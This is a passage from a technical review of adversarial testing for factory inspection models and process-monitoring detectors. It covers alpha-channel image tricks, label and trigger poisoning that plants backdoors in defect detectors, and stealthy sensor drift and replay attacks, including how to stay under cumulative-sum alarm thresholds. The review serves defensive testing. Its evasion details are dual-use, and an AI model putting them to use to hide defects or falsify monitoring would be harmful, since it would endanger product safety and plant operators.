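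The shifted copies preserve ordinary accuracy best, losing at most 2.4 percentage points compared with the undefended detector, but they require eight passes through the network for each part. The defence also looks weaker against an adaptive attack, which lowered AUROC to 67.1% on MVTec AD and 55.4% on MPDD. On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC at 62.5% rather than 61.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a stronger adaptive attack was probably possible.

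COBRA and PatchGuard lose much more performance on unaltered images. Both score about ten points below standard detectors on unaltered MVTec AD images, but part of that gap comes from using different networks. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without it, and average AUROC on unaltered images rose from 84.1% to 90.7%. That average covers ten datasets, several unrelated to inspection, such as handwritten digits.

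AUROC alone doesn't show whether a ten-point loss will make a detector unusable on a production line. On one group of real-world products, Baitieva and colleagues found that PatchCore had an AUROC of 86.5% and passed 49.6% of good parts when the threshold was set to miss 2% of defective ones. On the component described earlier, its AUROC was slightly higher, but it passed only 16.5% of good parts. Anyone considering a hardened model should therefore measure how many good parts it passes when the threshold is set to the line's own limit for missed defects.

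Averages also hide large differences between products. COBRA scored 99.5% under attack on wire grids but 36.4% on screws. On carpet, its reported score was higher under attack (84.9%) than without one (60.7%). A properly run attack shouldn't raise the score, since the attacker could have left the images alone. Independent reruns can also differ from the original results. Khan and Krawczyk measured 92.7% and 68.3% for PatchGuard on MVTec AD, where its developers had reported 88.1% and 71.1%. Differences of a few points between hardened models therefore mean little.

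García and colleagues found that adversarial training barely reduced the accuracy of weld inspection on unaltered images. Mean average precision fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with adversarial training alone and rose to 0.86 when they also added random noise. Without results under attack, we can't tell how much protection the retraining provided.

### One file that shows two pictures

Some image formats, such as PNG, can store an alpha value for each pixel, which controls transparency, alongside the red, green and blue values. An image viewer uses the alpha value to blend the picture with the background, but many vision programs discard it and pass only the three colours to the model. An alpha-channel attack exploits this difference so that a person and a model receive different pictures from the same file.

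Let M be the brightness of a pixel in the picture meant for the model, and H its brightness in the picture meant for a person, both between 0 (black) and 1 (white). On a white background, the viewer displays A·M + (1 − A), where A is the alpha value. Setting this equal to H gives

A = (1 − H) / (1 − M).

If the model's pixel value M is 0.2 and the value a person sees on a white background, H, is 0.7, the alpha value A is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The viewer displays 0.7, while a program that discards the alpha value passes 0.2 to the model. A can't exceed 1, so the model's picture must be at least as dark as the person's at every pixel. On a black background, the same pixel would appear at 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075, so opening a suspicious file on black and then on white is a quick way to expose the attack.

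*Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024) described the method before Jiang and colleagues applied it to inspection. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), the method works only if the model's software discards the alpha channel, the viewer keeps it, and the hidden picture is in shades of grey. Fu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jiang's, write that most industrial models process the alpha channel by default, which contradicts the first requirement. A tester should check whether the line's own software discards the alpha channel.

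Jiang and colleagues made a file that looked like a screw thread to a person but contained a cat in its colour channels. Several general-purpose vision-language models described such files as showing animals or plants. This confirms that the trick works on software that discards transparency, but the evidence for inspection models is weaker. The researchers tested YOLO, a common object detector, by mixing altered files into its training data, which is data poisoning. Their table lists 14.6 as the percentage drop in the detector's accuracy, but in the text they treat the figures in that column as the accuracy that remained. For welds, circuit boards and cracked metal, the published numbers measure how different the two pictures were, not how many defects the model missed.

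*A Multi-Dimensional Vision-Based System for External Thread Defect Detection* (2026) also reports that a newer version of YOLO missed thread defects after an alpha-channel attack. But the attack seems poorly suited to getting defective parts past inspection on a running line, because an ordinary picture of a sound part would fool both the model and any reviewer. Transparency is more useful when a person has to approve a picture that the model will interpret differently, as when staff check training images.

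The proposed defence reconstructs both pictures and compares their brightness distributions and individual pixels. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered images, it missed 4.6% of the altered ones and falsely flagged 3.2% of the normal ones. Many factories could use a simpler rule and have the software reject any file that contains transparency, because industrial cameras normally produce images without it.

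### From altered files to altered parts

Nearly all the evidence on inspection comes from digital tests. None of these studies of inspection models altered a physical part, lamp or lens, and Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to future work. No test with a printed or physically marked industrial part has turned up so far, though manufacturers may have run some privately. The main threat from someone outside the factory, that a supplier could get defective parts accepted by marking them, therefore remains unproven.

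Fooling an inspection system by altering the part itself is likely to be difficult. As with road signs, the camera can distort finely calculated pixel changes, and a 3% change in brightness would be hard to reproduce on steel. A pattern strong enough to survive the camera may raise an anomaly detector's score because the pattern is itself unusual. A visible patch has a better chance against a supervised detector, which may ignore a mark unlike any defect in its training data.

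In the attacker's favour, some printed patterns still work when seen through a camera, as the road-sign tests showed, and a fixed camera removes much of the variation that makes others fail. The closest physical setting to industrial inspection may be a shop checkout that recognises products by camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes work by Liu and colleagues on a patch designed to mislead such systems. But a checkout identifies whole products, whereas an inspection model has to find a small flaw in a product whose type is already known.

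A supplier can also hide a defect more simply, by filling, polishing or painting over it. Any test of a designed mark should include parts with defects hidden in these ways. If filler gets as many defective parts accepted as an optimised pattern does, hardening the model against adversarial examples won't solve the problem, and the factory may need a measurement that doesn't depend on the surface.

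### Measuring ordinary shifts first

García and colleagues applied simulated disturbances to their weld images at five levels of severity. Mean average precision fell from 0.85 at the mildest level to 0.35 at the most severe. With adversarial training and noise, it still fell from 0.87 to 0.37. The drop at the highest severity was larger than any in the steel attack, although the datasets and detectors differed.

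They don't give separate results for lighting, focus and surface finish. A factory needs separate results because each problem has a different remedy. Fu and colleagues describe how vibration blurs thread images, too little light hides detail inside a thread, and highlights on shiny metal can look like defects. A new batch with a smoother finish could therefore cause false rejects even if the parts and camera are fine.

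Before trying an attack, testers should photograph the same sound and defective parts while changing one condition at a time within the line's normal range. They can dim the lamps, move the camera slightly out of focus, and use parts with a different finish or a thin film of oil. They can then restore the normal settings and test the altered parts alongside parts that carry a harmless mark of the same size.

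Suppose the line accepts 4 of 200 defective parts under normal conditions, 15 when the lamps are 10% dimmer, 16 with an ordinary mark and 17 with the designed mark. The designed mark adds almost nothing to the effect of an ordinary one, and dimmer lamps do nearly as much harm. If the line instead accepts 90 parts with the designed mark, covering part of the surface or a normal change in lighting can't explain the result. Testers should then remove each accepted part and put it back several times, because a mark that works in only one exact position is much less useful to a supplier, who can't control how the part sits under the camera.

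## Checking inspection training data for planted errors

An insider who can't alter images on a running line may still be able to alter the inspection model's training images. Such a change can affect every part the model later inspects, even if the attacker is no longer present.

### Why a few altered images can matter

Defects are rare in a good factory, so each image of one strongly influences the model. *Solid Surfaces Defects and Detection*, an overview of recent research, lists scarce and unbalanced samples among the main challenges in steel inspection. If a training set has 10,000 images of sound parts and 100 of one type of crack, relabelling 20 of the crack images as sound changes about 0.2% of the data but a fifth of the examples of that crack.

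Often only a few people know a product well enough to label its defects, so one careless or dishonest person can affect much of the data. Jarrod Anderson points out in a trade-press article, *Machine learning backdoors and adversarial threats*, that firms short of AI staff may outsource their AI work or start from a pretrained model published online. These firms may never see some of the data used to train their model. In federated learning, several firms train one model together without pooling their images, so none of them can inspect the others' data. *PoiCGAN* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on models trained this way.

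Each new product, coating or camera may require retraining, which gives an attacker another opportunity to plant errors in the training data. If the factory adds images of accepted parts to the next training set and labels them defect-free, every defective part that passed inspection adds a mislabelled image.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy and poisoning that doesn't

Some data poisoning makes the model less accurate overall. If an attacker flips labels at random, for example, the model gets worse at telling sound parts from defective ones, even in ordinary images. Testing the model on correctly labeled images can reveal this.

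*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) explains that a backdoor's trigger predicts the attacker's chosen output so well in the poisoned examples that the model learns it as a shortcut. On clean inputs, the model still uses what it learned from the other examples, so it stays accurate on them. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found this pattern in an industrial fault detector, which classified clean data well and failed when the trigger was present.

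The two kinds of poisoning therefore need different measurements. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measures both on clean test images and also reports an attack success rate for backdoors.

Anomaly detectors are also vulnerable to planted errors, even if they learn mainly from defect-free parts. In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) put subtle triggers into normal images, kept the labels correct, and trained a detector to treat the triggers as harmless.

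### Poisoned labels in steel inspection

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Finland's VTT research centre tested data poisoning on steel surface inspection in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026). They trained a popular object detector on steel manufacturing images, altering either the images or their labels. They aimed to make the detector misjudge how critical a defect was, estimate its size wrongly, or miss it.

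Altering the labels caused significant errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Altering the images had little effect on accuracy, even when the researchers poisoned more than half the samples in a class. This is likely because a model learns wrong answers directly from wrong labels, but still learns mostly the right ones from altered images with correct labels.

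The researchers' summary does not list missed defects among the main effects, so the study is better evidence that poisoning can get a serious flaw graded as minor than that it can make the system miss the flaw. A wrong grade can still let a seriously flawed part through if the line accepts minor flaws. The result for altered images concerns accuracy, which a backdoor would leave unchanged, so it doesn't rule out using altered images to plant a backdoor.

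### A light spot that hides weld cracks

In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a weld inspection model. They welded thin sheets of stainless steel with a laser, pulled on the sheets to crack some of the welds, and filmed the process with a high-speed camera. A small neural network classified each frame as cracked or not. Without poisoning, it was 99.26% accurate.

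The trigger was a round spot of light, brightest at its centre. Huo and colleagues chose it because stray light is common during welding and wouldn't look suspicious. In their scenario, the attacker can alter the training data but doesn't know the network's design or control its training.

In one version, they added the spot to frames showing cracks and changed the labels to "no crack". In the other, they added it only to crack-free frames and left the labels correct. The second version worked poorly until they also raised the contrast of those frames, which made the ordinary features harder to learn, so the model relied more on the spot.

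| Labels | Training frames altered | Cracked frames missed with the spot | Accuracy without the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 5% of cracked frames | 58.3% | 99.1% |
| Changed | 10% of cracked frames | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Correct | 10% of crack-free frames | 62.9% | 98.4% |
| Correct | 30% of crack-free frames | 75.4% | 98.8% |
| Correct | 50% of crack-free frames | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Correct | 70% of crack-free frames | 100% | 92.2% |

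Cracked frames are the smaller group, so altering 10% of them changed only 2% of the whole dataset, while altering half the crack-free frames changed 40%. An attacker who can edit labels therefore needs access to far less of the dataset than one who can only edit pictures. The best settings succeeded over 90% of the time when the spot was in the centre of the image, but 46% to 86% of the time when it was near the corners.

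The study doesn't report how often the unpoisoned model missed cracks under the same spot, which is an important control. A bright spot in the middle of the image might hide a crack from any model. Even at the lowest poisoning rates, the model missed the crack in about 60% of cracked frames, and the spot alone may explain some of these misses. The rise to over 90% with more poisoned data is better evidence that the model learned the trigger.

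The success rate is also measured per frame, not per weld. In one example, the poisoned models reported a crack 122 and 132 frames later than they did without the spot. At the camera's frame rate, that delay is about 0.16 seconds, or just under 3 mm of weld. A line that rejects a weld after a single crack alarm would still have rejected this one, but a system that adjusts the laser during welding would have reacted late. All the published miss rates are consistent with a test on 175 cracked frames, about as many as one weld video contains, so the results may depend heavily on one weld.

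Neither study tested a trigger on a real part. Huo and colleagues calculated the light spot and added it to image files, and the steel researchers describe changing only a dataset. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues in which models trained with synthetic triggers responded less reliably to physical ones. *DETOUR* (2026) explains that lighting, printing and materials can weaken a trigger blended into an image. Light from a real lamp on curved, shiny metal might form a different pattern from the calculated spot, so a tester would have to measure its effect.

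### Why a hold-out test misses a backdoor

Developers usually set aside part of their data, called the hold-out set, and test the finished model on it. Let m be the share of ordinary defective parts that the model misses, q the share it misses when the trigger is present, and p the share of defective test images that carry the trigger. The measured miss rate is

M = (1 − p)·m + p·q.

If no test image carries the trigger, p is zero and M equals m, whatever the value of q. For example, if the hold-out set has 200 trigger-free images of defective parts and the model misses 5% of them, the test records 10 misses whether the trigger works half the time, 99% of the time or always.

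A few triggered images wouldn't help much. If two of the 200 carried the trigger and it worked 99% of the time, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 to about 12, but chance alone often changes the count by three.

A random split can hide planted errors even when the test set contains the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to 40 images of defective parts and labels them "sound", and the developer then sets aside a random fifth of all the data for testing. About eight of the altered images end up in the test set. The model classifies them as sound, which matches their false labels, so they are counted as correct.

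General poisoning can go undetected when the hold-out set contains the same errors as the training data. If a labeller draws every defect box 30% too small in both sets, the model learns to draw small boxes and still scores well on the hold-out set. Test images and labels should therefore come from people who had no part in preparing the training data.

### Provenance and independent relabelling

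The easiest check is to establish where each image and label came from. The factory should record the part's serial number, the camera, the time, the labeller and any later change. It should also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It should keep the same records for pretrained models.

Checking files against their recorded hashes detects any that someone added, replaced or relabelled after the record began. It misses errors that were already there, such as a supplier's altered pictures, and wrong labels entered by someone with permission, because a valid hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was recorded.

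Independent relabelling can find those wrong labels. Someone from outside the original team labels a random sample without seeing the first labels, and examines the part itself if it still exists. If a share c of the labels is false, a sample of n images contains at least one false label with probability

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If 2% of the labels are false, as in the weld attack with changed labels, a random sample of 150 images has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one label in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 14%. Testers should therefore take extra samples from new suppliers, recent batches, and images that resemble known defects but are labelled as sound.

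Recognising a planted error is harder than finding a disagreement. *Learning Trustworthy Model from Noisy Labels based on Rough Set* (2023) points out that a surface defect often has the same material, colour and texture as its background, so its edge is a region rather than a line. Honest labellers will draw that edge differently. If they disagree on 5% of images, a sample of 150 would contain about seven or eight honest disagreements and perhaps three planted ones. Testers should look for a pattern, such as errors that nearly all label defective parts as sound, come from one account or occur in images with the same visible mark.

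Relabelling a large enough sample would have exposed the weld attack with changed labels. It would have missed the version with correct labels, as well as the poisoned normal images in *BadSAD*, because a second labeller would have agreed with the first.

### Comparing with a model trained on trusted data

For the next check, the factory trains a second model of the same design on images that its own staff took and labelled under supervision. Testers then run both models on the same images and examine those for which the models give different results. The test images should include recent production images as well as the hold-out set, because production images are more likely to show parts that an attacker has marked.

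This comparison can detect general label poisoning, including poisoning that makes the main model consistently underrate the size or severity of defects. It detects a backdoor only if some of the pictures contain the trigger. In that case, the main model accepts a group of parts that the trusted model rejects, and those parts may share a mark or a patch of light.

The trusted set is usually small, so the second model will make more ordinary errors, which someone has to sort through. The comparison also fails if both models start from the same backdoored pretrained network. Using different pretrained networks avoids this but adds disagreements unrelated to poisoning.

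### Searching for triggers

Testers can search the training images for planted marks. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoDetect* with a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles. They found that existing methods worked poorly, including several anomaly detectors designed for industrial inspection. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network tends to rebuild unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one slice of an image suggests a planted mark.

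AutoDetect outperformed existing methods, but it was tested against an attack that used conspicuous patches and needed a substantial share of poisoned data to work. A soft light spot might be much easier to reconstruct and so go undetected. Ordinary dirt and reflections on metal could also cause false alarms.

Other methods check the trained model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) builds trigger templates from general descriptions of possible attacks, then tries candidate triggers on a few example images until one reliably changes the output. This suits a factory with little data, but it can miss a trigger that fits none of the templates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) requires no knowledge of the trigger or access to the model's weights. It examines the candidate boxes a detector produces before removing duplicates, so it can't be used if the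 supplier provides only the final boxes.

A factory can also search for backdoors itself by adding marks that occur in the plant, such as light spots, oil stains, chalk and labels, to images of defective parts and running both the suspect model and the trusted one on them. If both models miss the defect, the mark is probably hiding it, but if only the suspect model misses it, a backdoor is a plausible explanation. Huo and colleagues' study would have been more convincing with this comparison.

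If a search finds a backdoor, the safest response is to retrain from data that passed the earlier checks. *NT-ML* (2025) instead proposes removing the backdoor by training two networks that learn from each other. The method worked well against six attacks on benchmark datasets, but it requires users to supply additional data and was not tested against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Known defective parts under physical control

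The last check uses real parts. The factory collects defective parts of each important type and confirms the defects by a method independent of the inspection model, such as X-ray or cutting open a matching sample. It keeps these parts locked away from anyone who supplies training data. Testers run them through the inspection station, first unmarked and then with the marks and lighting changes from the software search, and test the same parts with the trusted model. They also include some sound parts, since a model that rejects everything would otherwise pass.

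Testing the model on physical parts at the inspection station detects general poisoning that makes it miss defects. This works even if every stored label is false in the same way, because the test doesn't use those labels. The test also shows whether a trigger found in software works on metal under the station's lamps. Some of the parts can later serve as references for routine checks.

The number of parts limits how low an escape rate the test can establish. If the model rejects all 60 defective parts carrying one kind of mark, the true escape rate for that mark could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. That result would rule out a backdoor triggered by that mark and as reliable as the one in the weld study, but the model could still contain a backdoor triggered by a mark nobody tested.

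## Testing process monitoring against false measurements

The hardness of a steel sheet and the safety of drinking water depend partly on conditions that cameras don't record. Factories control these conditions with sensors for temperature, pressure, level, flow and vibration, and often judge the product from the same readings.

### One reading, two uses

Suppose a furnace should heat steel sheets to 850 °C, and someone makes its temperature sensor read 20 °C too high. The controller lowers the heat until the sensor reads 850 °C, so the sheets reach only 830 °C and are spoiled. The quality record uses the same sensor, so it shows 850 °C for every sheet and hides the fault.

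Other sensors can fail in the same way. If a flow meter reads too high, too little of an ingredient enters the mix while the batch record lists the full amount. A falsely low pressure reading makes a moulding press squeeze too hard, and a falsely low level reading can make a tank overflow. Vibration readings may be used both to slow a machine tool that chatters and to flag parts with a poor finish, so a falsely low reading prevents both. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, simulated a water plant in which hot water stands in for chlorine. The temperature of the mixture therefore indicates the dose, so a false temperature reading would change the dose and cause it to be misreported.

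A control loop can also hide a fault even when every sensor is accurate. In one scenario of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, the pressure of a feed drops and the controller compensates through a valve. The evidence of the fault is then in the valve command, so a monitoring system should log commands as well as measurements. The method in *LaplaceDiag* (2026) identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 evaluations, but these came from three models run on the same 83 recordings. Each estimate used 19.2 hours of data.

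### Four kinds of false reading

Let y be the true reading at time t. The table shows what the system receives under each manipulation.

| Manipulation | Reading received | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y + c, with c constant | A jump when it starts |
| Slow drift | y + k·t, with k small | A growing disagreement with other instruments |
| Replay | The reading from some earlier time | No response when the process changes |
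| Designed change | y + δ, with δ small and chosen to mislead a model | Readings that don't fit together |

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that an attacker can control the amount of damage and avoid triggering an alarm by staying close to the expected behaviour and adding a little false information at each step. Slow drift is the simplest example.

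Attackers can replay recorded sensor readings to show operators a healthy plant during an attack, as the Stuxnet malware did. An operator can test for replay by changing a set point slightly, because recorded readings won't respond to the change. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) assumes a passive monitoring system that never probes the plant in this way.

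The effect of a false reading also depends on where an attacker introduces it. Falsifying a reading before it reaches the controller changes the process. Altering only the copy sent to the monitoring system doesn't affect the process, but it can conceal a fault or another attack. According to the concealment study, an attacker could alter that copy through the computer running the detector or the server that stores the readings, without touching a sensor.

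### Residuals and the cumulative sum

The simplest alarm triggers when a single residual r, the gap between a reading and its predicted value, is too large. The cumulative-sum rule also catches smaller errors that persist:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b ), with an alarm if Sₜ > h.

At each step, the system adds the size of the residual to a running sum and subtracts an allowance b for ordinary noise. The sum never falls below zero, so a long period of small residuals can't offset a later error.

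Suppose a tank gauge gives one reading a second, b is 1 mm and h is 10 mm. The predictor starts from the last reading and adds the change expected from the flows. The true level is steady, and noise is negligible. An attacker raises the reading by 0.5 mm per second. Each prediction starts from a reading that already contains the earlier error, so the residual is only the latest 0.5 mm. The sum would change by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 mm, so it stays at zero. After ten minutes, the reading is 300 mm too high without an alarm.

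The rule works well against cruder attacks. With a drift of 2 mm per second, the sum grows by 1 mm per second and passes the threshold after 11 seconds, when the reading is 22 mm wrong. A sudden bias of 30 cm triggers the alarm at once. But a bias of 8 mm raises the sum to only 7 mm. The residual then returns to zero and the sum falls, although the reading is still wrong.

An attacker who knows the settings can do more damage than this. To avoid an alarm over n readings, the residual sizes can add up to at most

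n·b + h.

With 600 readings, the limit is 610 mm, about twice the error in the example. Lowering the allowance reduces the limit, but ordinary noise then causes more false alarms. The poster *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* proposes comparing detectors by plotting the greatest impact of an undetected attack against the average time between false alarms. This comparison is more useful than a detection rate for a fixed set of attacks, because an attacker can adjust the drift to evade the detector.

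Adding signed residuals instead of their absolute values allows a smaller allowance, because random noise largely cancels out. With an allowance of 0.25 mm, the drift of 0.5 mm per second would exceed the threshold after 41 seconds. The attacker could then slow the drift to 0.25 mm per second and still build up an error of 15 cm in ten minutes.

### Mass balances and second gauges

A mass balance compares the level with all the water that has entered and left the tank since a trusted starting point. If A is the tank's cross-sectional area, the expected change in level is

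ΔL = (V_in − V_out) / A.

Suppose A is 2 m² and water flows in and out at 5 m³ per hour. During the ten-minute attack, the flow meters each record about 0.83 m³, so the level should not have changed. The gauge shows a rise of 30 cm, which would need another 0.6 m³ of water. If each meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error explains at most about 8 mm of the rise.

On a working line, the controller would probably respond to the false rise by letting water out. The reading could then stay at its set point while the real level fell by 30 cm. The balance still exposes the attack, because the meters record 0.6 m³ more water leaving than entering while the level reading stays the same.

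But meter errors also add up. Over a day, a 1% error in each meter could amount to 1.2 m of water in this tank, so an attacker who slowed the drift to 0.8 mm per minute could stay within the meters' error. The plant needs to reset the balance regularly against a physical measurement, such as a reading from a dipstick or sight glass.

A second gauge detects the drift faster. If the two readings normally stay within 1 cm of each other, the original drift pushes them further apart than that after about 20 seconds. The second gauge should have its own cable and controller, and preferably a different measuring principle, because otherwise one intrusion could falsify both. If the readings diverge, the mass balance can help show which gauge is wrong.

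To pass the balance check as well, the attacker would have to make the inflow meter read 8.6 m³ per hour instead of 5. That would contradict the upstream tank's level reading, so they would have to alter that too. Temperature allows a similar check, because heat put into a furnace must end up in the product, the exhaust or the losses. A pump's electricity use provides another, since pumping more water takes more energy. Moradpoor and colleagues recorded the voltage and current of both their pumps, but their detectors used only the cold-water pump's voltage.

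### Six attacks on a simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process has five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper (*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, 2025). Researchers use it to train models that recognise faults from its readings. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues tested three such models on data with 28 kinds of fault. Each model received 32 successive values of each of 52 variables and classified them as either one of the faults or the normal state.

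The attacks could move every value by up to ε standard deviations. If a temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, an ε of 0.015 allows a change of 0.03 °C and an ε of 0.30 allows 0.6 °C. The table gives accuracy for a plain multilayer network (MLP), a recurrent network (GRU) and a convolutional network (TCN).

| Attack | MLP, ε 0.015 | MLP, ε 0.30 | GRU, ε 0.015 | GRU, ε 0.30 | TCN, ε 0.015 | TCN, ε 0.30 |
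|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Random noise | 89% | 50% | 90% | 40% | 89% | 42% |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 60% | 46% | 55% | 30% | 57% | 31% |
| FGSM on a substitute model | 65% | 31% | 71% | 28% | 62% | 33% |
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 54% | 46% | 53% | 14% | 55% | 29% |
| DeepFool | 61% | 24% | 50% | 26% | 57% | 31% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 61% | 24% | 54% | 22% | 58% | 19% |

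DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack also use the model's gradient, but they search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Their published results for the MLP are identical at all eleven strengths, which may be a copying error.

The results at the lower strength are the best evidence that the design of the changes matters, because random noise did almost no harm while the designed changes cut accuracy to between 50% and 71%. At the higher strength, noise alone halved the accuracy of two models, so much of the drop reflects how fragile the models are. Reporting only the GRU's fall from 91% to 14% would leave this out.

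The substitute-model attack needed only the real model's inputs and outputs, so an insider who can copy the plant's data could prepare the attack without the model's code.

Accuracy also counts mistaking one fault for another the same as mistaking a fault for normal operation. Only the second error would let the plant keep running without an alarm, so it matters most for concealment, and testers should count it separately.

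Pozdnyakov and colleagues then tried five defences and a combination of two. An autoencoder rebuilds the readings before the model classifies them, quantisation rounds them to fixed levels, and gradient regularisation trains the model to respond less to small changes. Defensive distillation trains a copy of the model in a way that hides its gradient. The table gives the TCN's accuracy with negligible noise and under four attacks at ε = 0.30.

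| Defence | Faint noise | Strong noise | Substitute model | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 42% | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Autoencoder | 75% | 72% | 53% | 66% | 64% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 45% | 37% | 30% | 71% |
| Gradient regularisation | 79% | 48% | 35% | 19% | 5% |
| Distillation | 91% | 42% | 26% | 81% | 23% |
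| Adversarial training and quantisation | 86% | 76% | 74% | 42% | 76% |

Distillation appears to work very well against PGD, but an attacker can get around the hidden gradient by using a substitute model, which cuts accuracy to 26%. Adversarial training remained effective against every attack but lowered accuracy in ordinary operation by about 13 percentage points. The same team's test tool, *AADMIP* (2024), recommends quantisation for most attack strengths, but this recommendation comes from an example that used only the Carlini and Wagner attack. Quantisation hardly helped against PGD.

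### Changing a single variable

The six attacks changed all 52 variables, which few attackers could do. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) lists 41 process measurements and 11 manipulated variables, such as valve settings, for the Tennessee Eastman process. An attacker with access only to the sensors could not change the manipulated variables, which make up about a fifth of the total.

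Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, limited the attacker to changing one variable, without access to the model's internals. The attacker chooses a variable whose change will be hard to see when engineers plot the data in two dimensions. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the attack's success rate was close to that of the strongest gradient attack of its type, which changes every variable, and on a dataset of steel plates it was higher. Zhuo and colleagues also report that training on data altered this way defended the classifiers efficiently and improved their accuracy.

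Their summary compares success rates but doesn't give accuracy before and after, so its results can't be compared with the table above. The size of the change also matters. A large change to one reading may fool a classifier as well as slight changes to 52, but a simple range check is more likely to catch the large change.

### Results from water-treatment testbeds

SWaT, a working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore, has supplied much of the attack data in this field. Its operators ran it normally for seven days, then carried out 36 attacks over four days. In one attack, they falsified a level sensor's readings and switched off a pump to make a tank overflow.

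In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered records from those attacks and trained detectors on the altered versions. Their method repeatedly changes whichever reading most affects a model's output. They report that the detectors were 95% accurate on the original records.

That figure is misleading because 88% of the test records were normal. A random forest detector labelled every record normal and scored 88% without catching any attack. The best detector caught 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%, with no false alarms. The training examples also came from the same attacks as the test records, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch new attacks. The published tables omit results for a detector trained without the altered records and the detection rate on altered records,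 so they don't show how much the method helped or how much harm the alterations could do.

Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023), in *AASI*, give clearer figures before and after an attack. They used data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed subjected to 15 physical attacks. Their detector found 97.2% of the attack samples in the test set. After they altered the most influential continuous readings in each sample, it classified 83.6% of the attack samples as normal. The 97.2% is probably inflated, since the training and test samples came from the same 15 attacks. They also allowed a reading to change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, more than eight times the largest change in the Tennessee Eastman study.

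Moradpoor and colleagues tested a neural network on their simulated chlorination plant. The network's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.74 under a one-step gradient attack and to 0.72 under an attack that selects influential readings. To simplify the data, they had reduced eight readings to four, which removed the flow of hot water and the voltage and current of its pump. In a real plant, the same reduction would discard direct evidence of how much chlorine the pump delivered and leave the detector more dependent on the reading an attacker would falsify.

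### Could the false values occur in a real plant?

The original attacks on the two testbeds physically affected the plant, but the researchers made the later changes by editing stored data. None of the studies in the table sent its designed changes through a live control loop.

| Study | What the attacker must change | Check against plant physics |
|---|---|---|
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | All 52 variables | None reported |
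| Zhuo and colleagues | One variable | None reported; other readings may contradict it |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Selected sensor and actuator records among 51 | None reported |
| Perales Gómez and colleagues | About a tenth of the inputs in each sample | Valid on/off values, but no mass or energy balance |
| Moradpoor and colleagues | Up to four readings | None reported |

The number of channels makes a large difference. In the 2019 concealment study, the attack worked less well when the attacker controlled fewer sensors. Vibration monitoring may be easier to attack in this respect. The bearing dataset in *AADMIP* has a single vibration sensor, so there is no second channel to check its readings against.

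Perales Gómez and colleagues take physical constraints more seriously than most. A valve can only be open or closed, so a simple rule would reject a record that shows one 40% open. They therefore copy such discrete values from similar normal records. They also use a random forest to check that each altered sample still looks abnormal, because they reason that a sample that has become normal would do no harm. This reasoning makes sense if the altered values are commands sent to the plant. But if the attacker changes only what the monitoring system receives, the plant stays in danger however normal the numbers look, and a perfectly normal record would hide the attack best. In either case, the random forest does not check for physical contradictions such as water flowing through a closed valve.

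Timing also constrains attackers. With overlapping windows of 32 readings, one reading can appear in 32 different inputs to the model. An attack calculated separately for each window may assign that reading a different false value each time. Someone tampering with the sensor has to choose one value that works in every window that contains the reading, before the later readings arrive.

A tester can build these limits into the attack. They can use a simulator or an isolated rig with an independent reference gauge, start with one false channel and add others until the alarm fails, without changing any false reading the system has already received. They should try bias, drift, replay and designed changes, first in the data going to the controller and then only in the copy used for monitoring. They should compare each run with random noise of the same size and with an ordinary change in load.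 The most useful results are the smallest number of false channels that defeats the alarm, and how far the true level, temperature or dose had moved from its target by the time an alarm sounded.

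## Working out the physical consequences

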